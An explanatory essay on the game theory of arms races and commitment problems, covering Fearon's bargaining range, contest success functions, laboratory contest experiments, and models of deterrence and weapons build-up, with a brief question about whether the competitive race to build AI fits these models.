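# Arming and racing when rivals cannot promise restraint, and whether the AI race fits the model

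## Why rivals who know the facts still cannot promise restraint

In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their means of fighting because the others do the same. Political scientists and economists often treat this as a problem about promises. Two governments may both know that they would be better off with fewer weapons, yet keep buying them because neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to stop. The result is either war or a peace in which both spend heavily on arms. This theory grew out of the study of war between states.

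### Why war is a puzzle

Governments know before they start a war that it will be destructive. The two sides could have agreed at the outset to whatever division of land or money the fighting produces, and kept everything the war destroyed. The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war fail to account for this. Even if a state expects to gain from fighting, an explanation still has to show why the two sides could not agree on a settlement they both preferred to war.

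Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 whoever wins. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each of them. Each should refuse any offer below 40, so A can get at most 60 from a settlement. Every split that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both sides better off than war.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs. A change in strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, the acceptable splits now give A between 60 and 80. Higher costs widen the range. In Fearon's own illustration, each side pays 20 for a war and the range runs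 from 30 to 70.

The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considered mild. The first is that a true probability of victory exists, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, though he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the prize can be divided. Even when the prize itself is hard to split, as in a dispute over which prince gets the Spanish throne, states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought both Louisiana and Alaska. A larger simplification is that each state is a single decision-maker that bears the losses from its own wars. Fearon set aside cases where leaders gain from a war while others die in it, though he thought such cases very important in practice.

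### Two ways for a good bargain to fail

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states fail to agree on a split, even if a range of splits acceptable to both nearly always exists. One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. If both A and B feel certain of victory, each values the war at 90, and no division of 100 can satisfy them both. Something like this happened between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and because revealing the war plan would have made it useless.

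The other explanation applies even when rivals have no secrets and make no mistakes. It starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no higher authority can enforce agreements between the parties. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon objected in 1995 that a lack of enforcement gives a state no reason to fight when a deal would do it less harm. Anarchy does, however, stop states from making promises that others can rely on. The result can be a commitment problem, in which a deal would leave all parties better off, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to.

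Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

The same thing can happen to the two states with the prize of 100. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time. Attacking first is now worth 65 − 10 = 55, so each state will keep the peace only if peace gives it at least 55. Together they need 110 and there is only 100 to share, so no split will keep the peace, even though both sides know all of these numbers. An even split would still be better for both than a war in which they attacked at once, which is worth 40 to each.

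Fearon doubted that many real wars fit this pure case. European governments in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems more likely to cause one. But commitment problems also take other forms, such as a rising state's inability to promise that it will not exploit its future strength. Powell (2004) pointed to a growing body of work, in economics and domestic politics as well as international relations, that explains wasteful outcomes by the inability to make binding promises, even when the bargainers have complete information. Powell (2006) then argued that disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw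 lots for the throne, but a loser who still has an army may not honor the draw.

### A peace that both sides keep paying for

The discussion so far has covered rivals who cannot promise not to attack. Rivals may also be unable to promise not to arm, which usually does not lead to war.

*Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005), a survey of economic models of anarchy, describes it through the choice between guns and butter, meaning between spending on arms and spending on things valued for themselves. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) had already put that choice into a model of two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. In Skaperdas's account, the two sides first choose their guns and then negotiate. They have good reasons to settle, since war is destructive and its outcome uncertain. But the terms depend on the guns each side has brought, and neither could commit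 itself beforehand to bring fewer, so both arm and then make peace. More recently, *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) also models two countries that arm first and then choose between war and settlement.

One of Skaperdas's examples shows how the same two states can either settle or fight. In each of two periods, they have 100 units of butter to divide, and each side spends 20 on guns.

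- If they settle, each gets half the butter and pays for its guns: 50 − 20 = 30.
- If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and each has an even chance at the remaining 80: 40 − 20 = 20.

In the present period alone, peace is worth 30 units to each side and war is worth 20. But if a war today eliminates the loser for good, the winner will have all 100 units in the next period and no need of guns. Each side has an even chance of winning, so war gives it an expected 50 units in the next period, compared with 30 from another period of armed peace. The better choice therefore depends on the discount factor (δ), the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Over both periods, war is worth 20 + 50δ and peace is worth 30 + 30δ, so war is better whenever δ is above one half.

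Patience makes these states more warlike, the reverse of what most people would guess, because their only reason to fight is the prospect of no longer having to arm. The example is stark, as Skaperdas acknowledged, and the result depends on that starkness. If the winner still had to spend 20 on guns against a third state, the future value of war would fall from 50 to 40, and neither state would gain by fighting at any δ below 1.

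Even if the two stay at peace, they waste a lot. With enforceable promises, they could disarm, split the butter and have 50 each, instead of the 30 each they get under the armed peace. The 40 units they lose between them are costs of anarchy, meaning what the parties lose, in arms spending or war, compared with a world where promises could be enforced. War is the more visible loss, but the losses from a long armed peace can add up to more because the arms spending recurs every period.

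The spending is wasteful because much of it cancels out. Under the simplest rule, each side's share of the butter equals its share of all the guns. Both sides get half whether they have 20 guns each or 10, so cutting from 20 to 10 together saves each side 10 guns. But if only one side cuts, its share of the butter falls. The table lists A's net result first, then B's.

| | B keeps 20 guns | B cuts to 10 |
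|---|---|---|
| **A keeps 20 guns** | 30, 30 | 47, 23 |
| **A cuts to 10** | 23, 47 | 40, 40 |

A does better with 20 guns whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So each ends up with 30, although both would prefer 40.

A British officer, W. G. Nicholson, worked through nearly the same table in a 1903 memo, which Jervis (1978) reprinted in a footnote to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Nicholson reasoned that if both built one, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". He still favored building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. Jervis noticed that Nicholson had not considered the fourth case, in which neither country built a railway.

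Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint. A can offer to stay at 10 guns for as long as B does and to go back to 20 permanently if B cheats. Cheating then gains B about 7 today but loses it 10 in every later period, so B keeps its word if its discount factor δ is at least 0.4. Restraint is therefore possible under anarchy, but each side must always have more to gain from keeping its word than from cheating, because only the victim can punish a cheat.

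The victim of a betrayal must also still be able to punish it. As Fearon said of the gunslingers, a threat of later punishment does not help someone whom the first betrayal kills. The danger is breakout, a sudden or secret build-up beyond an agreed or customary level, made before the rival can respond. Breakout limits the argument for equal cuts because, although halving both arsenals leaves relative strength unchanged, ten hidden guns double an arsenal of 10 and barely change one of 200. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modeled states whose weapons accumulate over time and found that two evenly matched rivals may keep building until a single period of breakout would not give either enough advantage to justify an attack. Some of what looks like waste is therefore needed to avoid tempting the other side to attack, a requirement he later called the "war constraint".

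### How this differs from the security dilemma

The security dilemma is the best-known account of why peaceful states arm against each other. By Jervis's definition, it arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened other states whatever the British intended.

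In the standard form of the argument, uncertainty causes the conflict. Each side would be content with things as they are but cannot be sure that the other would be. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) offers a good test: if each side had been able to read the other's motives or archives, much of the conflict would not have happened. In the table above, reading B's files would show A that B sincerely wants both sides to cut. But the files would also confirm what A already knew, that B does better by keeping its 20 guns, so A still could not count on B to cut.

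Fearon drew this distinction in 1995, when he stressed that the states in his commitment problems understand each other's motives perfectly. He drew it again in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), where states waste resources on arming to deter each other even when no state is uncertain about another's territorial ambitions. In a race, talks and visibly defensive forces can help governments that misread each other, but governments that read each other correctly and still cannot promise restraint need a way to catch a cheater early or make cheating unprofitable.

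The two ideas overlap more than this suggests. Jervis wrote in 1978 that leaders cannot bind their successors, which is a commitment problem, though he did not call it one. In 2001 he added a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology or a shifting balance of power keeps safety out of reach. He judged that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems that even the best diplomacy could not have ended. He was more willing to see a security dilemma in its arms competition, at least after the mid-1960s, when leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped for gain. A rivalry can involve both misread motives and unenforceable promises, and historians may need decades to work out how much each contributed.

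Companies and governments now compete to build the most capable AI, and no authority can make them all keep a promise to slow down. Is their race better modeled as arming, in which rivals keep spending without fighting, or as the kind of bargaining failure that leads to war?

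## Arming to win a larger share of what is disputed

Weapons can win a government better terms in a settlement even if it never fires them. Economists model this as a contest in which each side buys arms and the two divide a prize according to how heavily each has armed. Skaperdas credits Jack Hirshleifer, writing from the late 1980s, as the first economist to argue that people make a living partly by producing and partly by taking what others produce. But Trygve Haavelmo had already put both activities into a model in 1954.

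### How much each side spends

A contest model needs a contest success function, a formula that turns the parties' arms levels into shares of a prize or chances of winning. If the two sides have arms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the simplest version gives side 1 the share

*q* = *a*<sub>1</sub> / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>).

A side with twice its rival's arms gets two-thirds of the prize. If neither side has any arms, they split it evenly. The same formula can also represent a side's chance of winning the whole prize, and a side that cares only about its average result will arm by the same amount in either case.

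The prize is worth γ. Side 1 wins a share *q* of it and spends *a*<sub>1</sub> on arms, so it keeps γ*q* − *a*<sub>1</sub>. Each additional unit of arms costs one unit of the prize, so side 1 should keep buying as long as the next unit brings in more than that. If the prize is 100 and each side has 10 units of arms, one more unit brings its owner about 2.5. At 20 units each, another brings 1.25. At 25 each, another brings exactly 1, which only covers its cost, so both sides stop.

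In general, an extra unit of arms brings side 1

γ*a*<sub>2</sub> / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)².

When both sides have the same arms *a*, this comes to γ/(4*a*), which equals 1 when *a* = γ/4. Each side therefore spends a quarter of the prize. With a prize of 100, each spends 25, receives 50, and ends up with 25. They would have split the prize evenly without any arms, so together they spent half of it without changing either side's share.

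A side's best number of guns rises with its rival's, but only up to a point. Against a rival with 10 guns, a side does best with about 22, and against a rival with 25, it does best with 25. Against 50 it should cut back to about 21, and against 100 it should give up, because no number of guns would be worth the cost. Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018), in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, stressed that this differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where one choice is best whatever the other player does. If the only options are 10 and 20 guns, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but with the full range available, each side has to guess how many the other will choose.

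### More rivals and more decisive leads

Waste grows with the number of contestants. If *n* equal rivals compete under the same rule, each spends γ(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend the fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. For a prize of 100:

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

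As the number of contestants grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises toward the value of the whole prize. A new gun wins its owner a slice of the prize, but part of that slice comes out of the share the owner already had. That part is large for a contestant with half of all the guns, while one with a tenth of them takes nearly the whole slice from the others.

Waste also depends on how much a lead in arms increases a side's share. A more general formula raises each side's arms to a power *r*, so that side 1's share is *a*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> / (*a*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *a*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup>). A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59 percent of the prize when *r* is one half and 80 percent when *r* is 2. Two equal rivals competing for a prize γ each spend *r*γ/4. For a prize of 100, raising *r* from one half to 2 therefore increases their spending from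 12.5 each to 50 each, which together uses up the whole prize. If *r* were above 2, the formula would have both sides spend more than they receive. Each would do better to drop out, so no steady pair of arms levels exists. Skaperdas suggested that *r* was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

The split stays even only because the two sides are alike. In the fuller model, each country divides its resources between guns and butter, and its share of the combined butter depends on how many guns each side has. The country that is better at making butter gives up more butter for every gun, so it builds fewer. Under the simplest formula, a country four times as productive as its rival ends up with half as many guns as the rival and a third of the butter. Skaperdas saw something like this in the Central Asian peoples who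 conquered richer, settled states, though he warned against reading it as a law. In a more general version of the model, the more productive country can also be the more powerful one.

How the two sides settle also affects how much they arm. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of a prize of 100. Sides that expect to fight are competing for the 80 that would survive, so each buys 20 guns. If they expect instead to settle in proportion to their arms, they are competing for the full 100, so each buys 25. They arm more when they expect to settle, but each still ends up with more after paying for its guns, 25 rather than 20. They could do better by agreeing to share equally the 20 that war would have destroyed and to divide only the other 80 in proportion to their arms. Each would then buy 20 guns and end up with 30.

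In 2002, Skaperdas and two colleagues compared several bargaining rules. Rules that gave less weight to what each side could get from war led to less arming. He concluded that norms against threats can save substantial sums without changing who is stronger. But no one enforces those norms, and the better-armed side has an obvious reason to start making threats again.

### Restraint between rivals who meet again

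A and B each stayed at 10 guns under a deal that depended on a trigger strategy, the threat to answer any cheating with a permanent return to costly competition. Fearon used the same threat in his 2018 model, where arms influence how two states settle a set of disputed issues.

With the simple contest function and a prize of 100 in every period, two states with no arms receive 50 each per period. If one of them secretly buys a single gun, it takes nearly the whole 100, a gain of about 50. From the next period on, both return to 25 guns each, and the cheater nets 25 per period instead of 50. At a discount factor of δ, these later losses are worth 25δ/(1 − δ) today. That is at least 50 when δ is 2/3 or more, so two states this patient can sustain complete disarmament.

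Less patient rivals can still keep their spending below the level of open competition. In *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2024) derived the lowest spending that a trigger strategy can sustain for any δ. If δ is one half, each side can buy as few as 2.8 guns or so, compared with 25 under open competition. A cheater would then do best by buying about 14 guns, which gains it 22 once and loses it 22 in every later period. Once those later losses are discounted, cheating just breaks even. If δ is 0.2, the lowest sustainable level is about 15 guns each.

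Under this formula, a promise to disarm completely is the hardest to keep, because a single gun wins everything against an unarmed rival. If the rival keeps even three guns, a cheater has to spend much more and gets much less. Hirshleifer also studied a formula based on the difference between the two arsenals. An unarmed side still gets something under that formula, so the temptation to cheat on total disarmament is weaker.

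All of this assumes that punishment starts in the next period. If it starts only after *k* periods, the cheater collects nearly the whole prize *k* times, and the condition for complete disarmament becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 2/3. Two states that value each year at 90 percent of the one before can sustain zero arms if they punish cheating within three years, since 0.9³ is 0.73, but not if they take four, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66. Slow detection therefore makes disarmament harder to sustain, just as impatience does. Slow rearmament has the same effect, since a victim who spots the cheating at once may still need years to rearm. In a pure contest over terms, rearmament may well be the longer delay, because hidden weapons cannot win their owner better terms until the rival learns of them.

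Three years is a generous allowance, and the model probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Endless competition at 25 guns each is also an equilibrium, as is every level in between that the two sides are patient enough to sustain, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will settle on. The punishment also hurts the victim, who would do better to forgive the cheater and return to low arms, and a cheater who expects this has little to fear.

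### What people do in laboratory contests

Economists have run contests like this with volunteers for more than three decades, usually as a raffle. Each player buys tickets, one ticket wins, and nobody gets a refund. Players nearly always spend too much. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reported that spending in a sample of 30 such experiments was typically 72 percent above the equilibrium. With two players and a prize of 100, that would mean each spends 43, for a total of 86. In some experiments the average participant lost money.

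Several explanations have some support. In one experiment, Sheremeta had people compete for a prize and then for no prize. Those who spent money even when there was no prize also spent more when there was one, so some people seem to value winning itself. Other studies point to mistakes, a wish to come out ahead of the other player, and impulsiveness. Governments have staff to catch arithmetic errors, but they may value winning for its own sake as much as student participants do.

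The model does better at predicting the direction of changes. In laboratory experiments, total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and a weak player facing a strong one tends to spend less.

Repetition encourages restraint less than the theory allows. Brookins and colleagues recruited 240 participants at Chapman University to compete in pairs for a prize of 120 units, with an equilibrium spend of 30 units each. In the open-ended version, each contest had either a 50 or an 80 percent chance of leading to another against the same partner, and this chance serves as δ. Complete restraint needed a δ of about 0.66, so in theory only the 80 percent group could reach it. *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), the published version of the study, reports that people spent less when they expected a longer series, though the difference shrank as they gained experience.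 The 2018 working paper found no reliable difference, so the effect is probably not strong.

The 2021 version also compared raffles with contests in which the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending. Theory predicts the same spending in both. But in the longer sessions with more contests, players who divided the prize showed less restraint than players in raffles. Arming for better terms is more like dividing the prize than like a raffle.

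Deck and colleagues gave restraint an even better chance. Their 80 participants, mostly business undergraduates at the University of Alabama, competed in pairs for 1,000 lab dollars, with a five-in-six chance that each contest would lead to another. In theory, each pair could have spent nothing, while under open competition each player would have spent 250. Players in the ordinary version spent 334 on average, a third above the competitive level. One-off contests usually produce more overspending than this, so repetition may have reduced it.

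In a second version, the winner of each contest carried three-fifths of its tickets over to the next one. The theory predicts that this would slightly reduce a pair's total spending, from 500 lab dollars to about 452 once play settles down. Instead, winners and losers each spent about 500. In the second half of the sessions, the average pair spent 1,038 per contest (after the first in each series), slightly more than the prize of 1,000. For arms races this may be the most worrying of these results, because real weapons also last from one year to the next. Still, the players were strangers who earned about 15 dollars for an hour's work, and they had no way to negotiate.

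Unlike the players in these experiments, those in McBride and Skaperdas's *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014) could choose between settling and fighting. They could not make binding agreements about arms, and their future positions would be very different after a fight than after a settlement. People chose destructive conflict more often as the future became more important, in line with Skaperdas's two-period example. In the raffles, by contrast, a longer future gave players a reason for restraint.

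*The Costs of Conflict* builds on an earlier version of that experiment, again with pairs who repeatedly choose between splitting a resource and fighting over it. It questions the usual assumption that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily armed the two sides are. Its model predicts more cooperation if destruction grows with the size of the arsenals.

### When a side can attack

The contest model treats arms as pure waste apart from the share they win. Spending that also earns revenue would waste less. The model also assumes that states have purely material interests, which leaves out ideology and nationalism. Skaperdas counted this among the main weaknesses of the research.

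A more serious omission from the contest model is that neither side can attack. At worst, an unarmed state loses its share of the prize for a few periods before it rearms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, separated arming for leverage in negotiations from arming to deter an attack, then asked when two countries could live in peace without arms. In their model, each country decides how much to arm and whether to go to war without first seeing the other's choice.

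Suppose each country produces 100 units of butter, half of it safe and half open to seizure. If neither arms and they stay at peace, each keeps its 100 units. But if one country has no guns because it expects peace, the other can attack with a few guns, keep its own safe 50 units, and take whatever survives of the 100 exposed units. If the war destroys less than half of the exposed units and none of the safe ones, the attacker ends up better off than it would have been at peace. Both countries can foresee this, so neither can safely go without guns.

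Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that unarmed peace can survive if war is destructive enough, enough output is secure, and the two countries have similar resources. They cite a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have no army, including Costa Rica and Iceland, although seven of the 26 have treaties under which another country protects them. Most rivals can disarm only so far, however patient they are, because they could be attacked. In Fearon's 2018 model, the war constraint sets such a limit.

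## Arming to deter attack, and how far a build-up goes

Arms make an attack less attractive to a rival, but paying for them makes peace less attractive to the state that buys them. Powell built his 1993 guns-versus-butter model around this trade-off. In the model, arms last only one period, so each of the two states has to pay for its whole force again every period, much as it pays soldiers' wages.

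Powell found conditions under which neither state ever attacks. If both have few arms, either could quickly arm and win. If both have a great many, they have so little left to consume that even an evenly matched war looks better than staying at peace. Peace holds only at levels in between. On a graph with one state's arms on each axis, the peaceful combinations form a shape that Fearon compared to the cross-section of a lens. Both states do best at its lowest point, where they have only as many arms as they need to deter an attack.

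Powell also concluded that anarchy has little significance specific to international politics. Any two parties who can arm and fight under anarchy face the same calculation.

### The war constraint

In Fearon's 2018 model, arms deter attack and also win better terms on disputed issues. Two very patient states can stay at peace with arms level *a* only if

1 − *a* + γ/2 ≥ *p*(1, *a*)(γ − *c* + 1 + μ).

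Each state has resources of 1 in every period and spends *a* of them on arms. In peace, the states evenly split the disputed issues, which are worth γ. The left side is therefore a state's payoff in each period of peace, which is its resources minus its spending on arms plus half the value of the issues.

The right side is the state's expected payoff per period from a breakout, in which it puts all its resources into arms for one period and attacks a rival that still has only *a*. It wins with probability *p*(1, *a*), where the first number is the attacker's arms and the second the defender's. The winner takes all the issues, γ, keeps its own resources of 1, and never has to arm again. It also gains μ, the value it places on ruling the loser's territory, and bears *c*, the cost of the war. The loser gets nothing.

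A state consumes nothing during a breakout, but this temporary loss hardly matters if its discount factor δ is close to 1. A one-time war cost would hardly matter either, so the model subtracts *c* in every later period, as if war did permanent damage.

Suppose that γ is 0.8, *c* is 0.4 and μ is 0.2. Peace without arms would be worth 1.4 per period, and victory would be worth 1.6. Let a breakout succeed with probability

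*p* = 1/(1 + *a*/*m*),

where *m* is the offensive advantage, meaning anything that raises an attacker's chance of winning at given arms levels. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended Fearon's model and counted technology, doctrine, geography and nationalism among the things that can move *m*. Better siege weapons raise it, for example, because walls protect less. Defending in several layers lowers it.

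When *m* = 0.5, an attacker with the same arms as the defender wins a third of the time. If both states spend 10 percent of their resources on arms, peace is worth 1.30. A breakout would succeed 83 percent of the time and is worth 1.33, so each state would rather attack. If both spend 13 percent, peace and a breakout are both worth 1.27, so neither gains by attacking. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *m*.

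| Offensive advantage (*m*) | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Lowest peaceful arms level | Chance that a breakout succeeds at that level | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 4.5% | 85% | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13% | 79% | 1.27 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 20% | 75% | 1.20 |
| 0.65 | 39% | 27% | 71% | 1.13 |
| above about 0.67 | over 40% | none | | |

Doubling *m* from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly triples the arms needed for peace. As in Powell's model, peace also fails if the states arm too much. At *m* = 0.5, peace holds if both states spend between 13 and 77 percent. At 0.6 the range shrinks to between 20 and 60 percent, and near 0.67 it narrows to a single level of about 37 percent. At higher values of *m*, no arms level keeps the peace, even though a defender would still win most fights between equal forces.

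Bressler and colleagues proved that, as long as peace lasts, states always do worse as the offensive advantage grows. They also warned that governments have often misjudged the balance between offense and defense, usually by overestimating the attacker's chances. Two governments that believed *m* was 0.5 when it was 0.25 would each spend 13 percent of their resources on arms when 4.5 percent would be enough.

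### Arming makes more arming necessary

If arms cost nothing, 7.1 percent each would be enough to deter attack in the example with *m* = 0.5. But when A pays for its 7.1 percent, peace is worth less to A, so A is more tempted to attack B. B then needs more arms to deter A, and paying for them makes B more tempted to attack A. Once both have spent 7.1 percent, each needs 10.2 percent. Spending 10.2 percent raises the requirement to 11.6 percent, and spending 11.6 percent raises it to 12.3 percent. The increases keep shrinking, and the requirement levels off at 13 percent.

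This feedback loop accounts for nearly half of the final burden at *m* = 0.5, but only about a fifth at *m* = 0.25. When *m* is above 0.67, the steps never settle. Fearon traced the inefficiency in his model to this loop, in which each state adds to its rival's costs just by making itself safe.

The war constraint also limits how much an agreement can save. Under open competition over terms, each side would spend γ/4, or 20 percent here. Patient rivals can agree to spend less, but only down to the level that deters attack. An agreement can therefore cut each side's spending by about 15 percentage points at *m* = 0.25 and 7 at *m* = 0.5. At *m* = 0.6 it saves nothing, because deterrence alone requires the full 20 percent.

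An institution can remove the rest only if it can stop an attack or change the odds of one. Inspectors might change the odds by shortening the time a breakout stays hidden. If a state could put only half its resources into arms before its rival responded, the effect in this formula would be the same as halving *m*, and the required level would fall from 13 percent to 4.5 percent.

Raising the cost of war, *c*, from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the arms required at *m* = 0.5 from 13 percent to 6. At 0.6 the two states need no arms, because the damage cancels everything the winner would gain over an unarmed peace (γ/2 + μ). Greater ambition increases the requirement, which rises to 22 percent when μ goes from 0.2 to 0.3. States with no interest in each other's land may still have to arm. If μ is zero and *c* is 0.3, the lowest peaceful level is again 6 percent, because victory would still settle every disputed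 issue in the winner's favor.

Patience helps rivals keep a deal about terms, but it also makes conquest more tempting, as in Skaperdas's two-period example. With the payoffs that Bressler and colleagues used and *m* = 0.5, lowering δ from close to 1 to 0.9 reduces the required level from 13 percent to about 5 percent.

In the model, the more technology favors attackers, the less likely a breakout is to succeed. Its chance of success in the table falls from 85 percent at *m* = 0.25 to 79 percent at *m* = 0.5. States facing a larger offensive advantage keep more arms, which makes peace more expensive. They have less to lose by giving up that peace, so a smaller chance of victory is enough to tempt them to attack. To deter each other, they therefore have to keep enough arms to more than cancel the attacker's better odds. A historian who judged the offensive advantage by how often surprise attacks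 would have worked could easily mistake a larger advantage for a smaller one.

### Weapons that accumulate

Soldiers need paying every year, but warships and missiles last. Among the first formal models in political science was one of an arms race, which Lewis Fry Richardson published in *Mathematical Psychology of War* in 1919. For two identical countries with arms *x* and *y*, his equations are

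rate of change of *x* = *sy* − *fx* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *sx* − *fy* + *g*.

Here *s* is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, *f* is its population's resistance to the expense, and *g* is a standing grievance that makes it arm whatever the rival does. If *f* is 1 and *g* is 10, both countries end up with 20 units of arms when *s* is 0.5, and 50 when *s* is 0.8. If *s* is 1 or more, they never stop arming, because the reaction to the rival's arms and the grievance together always outweigh the resistance to the expense.

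Fearon objected in his 2011 draft that the two countries in these equations make no decisions. They react automatically, and neither can attack. Later models, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let the countries make decisions but still left out attack and the build-up of weapons over time. Powell's model allowed an attack, but arms lasted only one period. Fearon wanted a model in which countries make decisions, can attack, and build up weapons over time.

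In his simplest version, each state decides in every period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Weapons never wear out. An attacker wins for certain if it has at least *k* times the defender's arms, and otherwise loses everything. A high *k* therefore favors the defender, unlike a high *m*, which favors the attacker.

Suppose that *k* is 1.5 and both states start with nothing.

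- With 1 unit each, a state that builds once more while its rival does not has a lead of 2 to 1, which is enough to win.
- With 2 units each, the lead would be 3 to 2, which is just enough.
- With 3 units each, the lead would be 4 to 3, or 1.33, which is too small. Both states stop.

In general, the two states stop building at the first level where *a* + 1 is less than *ka*, which is the smallest whole number above 1/(*k* − 1). That level is 1 unit each for *k* = 3, 5 for *k* = 1.25, and 11 for *k* = 1.1. It rises without limit as *k* approaches 1, and at *k* = 1 the two states build in every period and never attack. This assumes that conquest is worth the cost of building. If it isn't, neither state builds anything.

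Arms in this model cost nothing to maintain, so a state stops paying for them once it stops building. Suppose each state receives 100 per period, a unit of arms costs 20 and δ is 0.9. In present-value terms, a state is left with an average of 98 per period under the build-up at *k* = 3, about 95 at *k* = 1.5, and 80 in the permanent race.

The stopping point also depends on how much a state can add before its rival notices. If it could add two units, then with *k* = 1.5 each state would need more than 4 units rather than more than 2. Fearon treated a larger hidden build-up as having the same effect as a larger advantage for the attacker.

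Assuming that a fixed ratio of arms guarantees victory is unrealistic, so Fearon also worked out a version in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. With one set of numbers, the lowest level at which neither state would gain from a breakout is 3 units of arms each. When he made the outcome depend more sharply on the balance of arms, that level rose to 6.

A state that falls slightly behind its rival faces a hard choice about whether to build more arms. Suppose that *k* is 1.5 and that A has 5 units to B's 4. A cannot win yet, but with one more unit it could. If B expects A to build, B should build too. But if A expects B to build, A has no reason to, so B can save its money, which gives A a reason to build after all. Neither state can therefore let its choice be predictable. Fearon interpreted this as leaders making a difficult decision without knowing their rival's exact preferences,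 rather than literally choosing at random. If building is cheap or the states are very patient, B will almost certainly catch up.

### Who arms, and when they can stop

Fearon also considered a race between a greedy state, which values new territory, and a contented state, which wants none. The contented state ends up with at least as many arms, and usually more, because it has to deter an attack. The greedy state has no attack to deter and gains nothing from weapons that its rival will match. In all five sets of numbers he tried, the race ended at least 97 percent of the time with the contented state holding one unit of arms and the greedy state holding none.

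A contented state that is unsure of its rival will often arm as well. In another version of Fearon's model, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy. Suppose that a unit of arms takes a fifth of a period's resources, δ is 0.9, and a two-to-one lead gives the attacker a two-thirds chance of winning. A contented state should then arm if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is more than about 3 percent. Better monitoring can make this worse by shortening each round of building. A shorter round takes fewer resources, so a cautious state has less reason to hold back.

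Negotiators can do less about a build-up in this model than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. No treaty can keep two states below the lowest stable level of arms, since one of them would break out and attack. But an agreement may help them cut back from a higher level. In one of Fearon's examples, both states are safe with 3 units each or 4 units each, but if one has 4 and the other 3, the stronger is tempted to attack. Neither can safely cut from 4 to 3 alone, so they would need an arms control agreement to do it together, which would be worthwhile if they saved enough on upkeep. From higher levels, the same states could make some cuts without any agreement.

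Real weapons also need crews, fuel and repairs. Fearon sketched what would happen if each unit had a running cost, but did not solve the whole model. Upkeep makes peace less valuable, so the feedback loop returns and the states have to build further before either feels safe. If upkeep is high enough, no stable level of arms exists. Running costs therefore bring back the upper edge of Powell's lens, which disappears when old weapons are free to keep.

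Starting from zero is another simplification, since no real rivals begin unarmed. Fearon thought it more natural to imagine two states holding stable levels of arms until something changes, such as a new weapon that favors attackers or a new government with larger ambitions. They would then build up to the next stable level and stop. This fits the historical record better than endless racing does. Governments adjust the size of their forces all the time, but large historical studies usually count only 20 to 30 arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War.

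### What countries pay

A country's military burden, the share of GDP it spends on its military, is the simplest measure of what arming costs. Fearon treated it as a rough guide to the costs of anarchy and linked heavy burdens to territorial rivalry. One would expect this link from the war constraint, because a rival that wants a neighbor's land has a high μ and takes more arms to deter.

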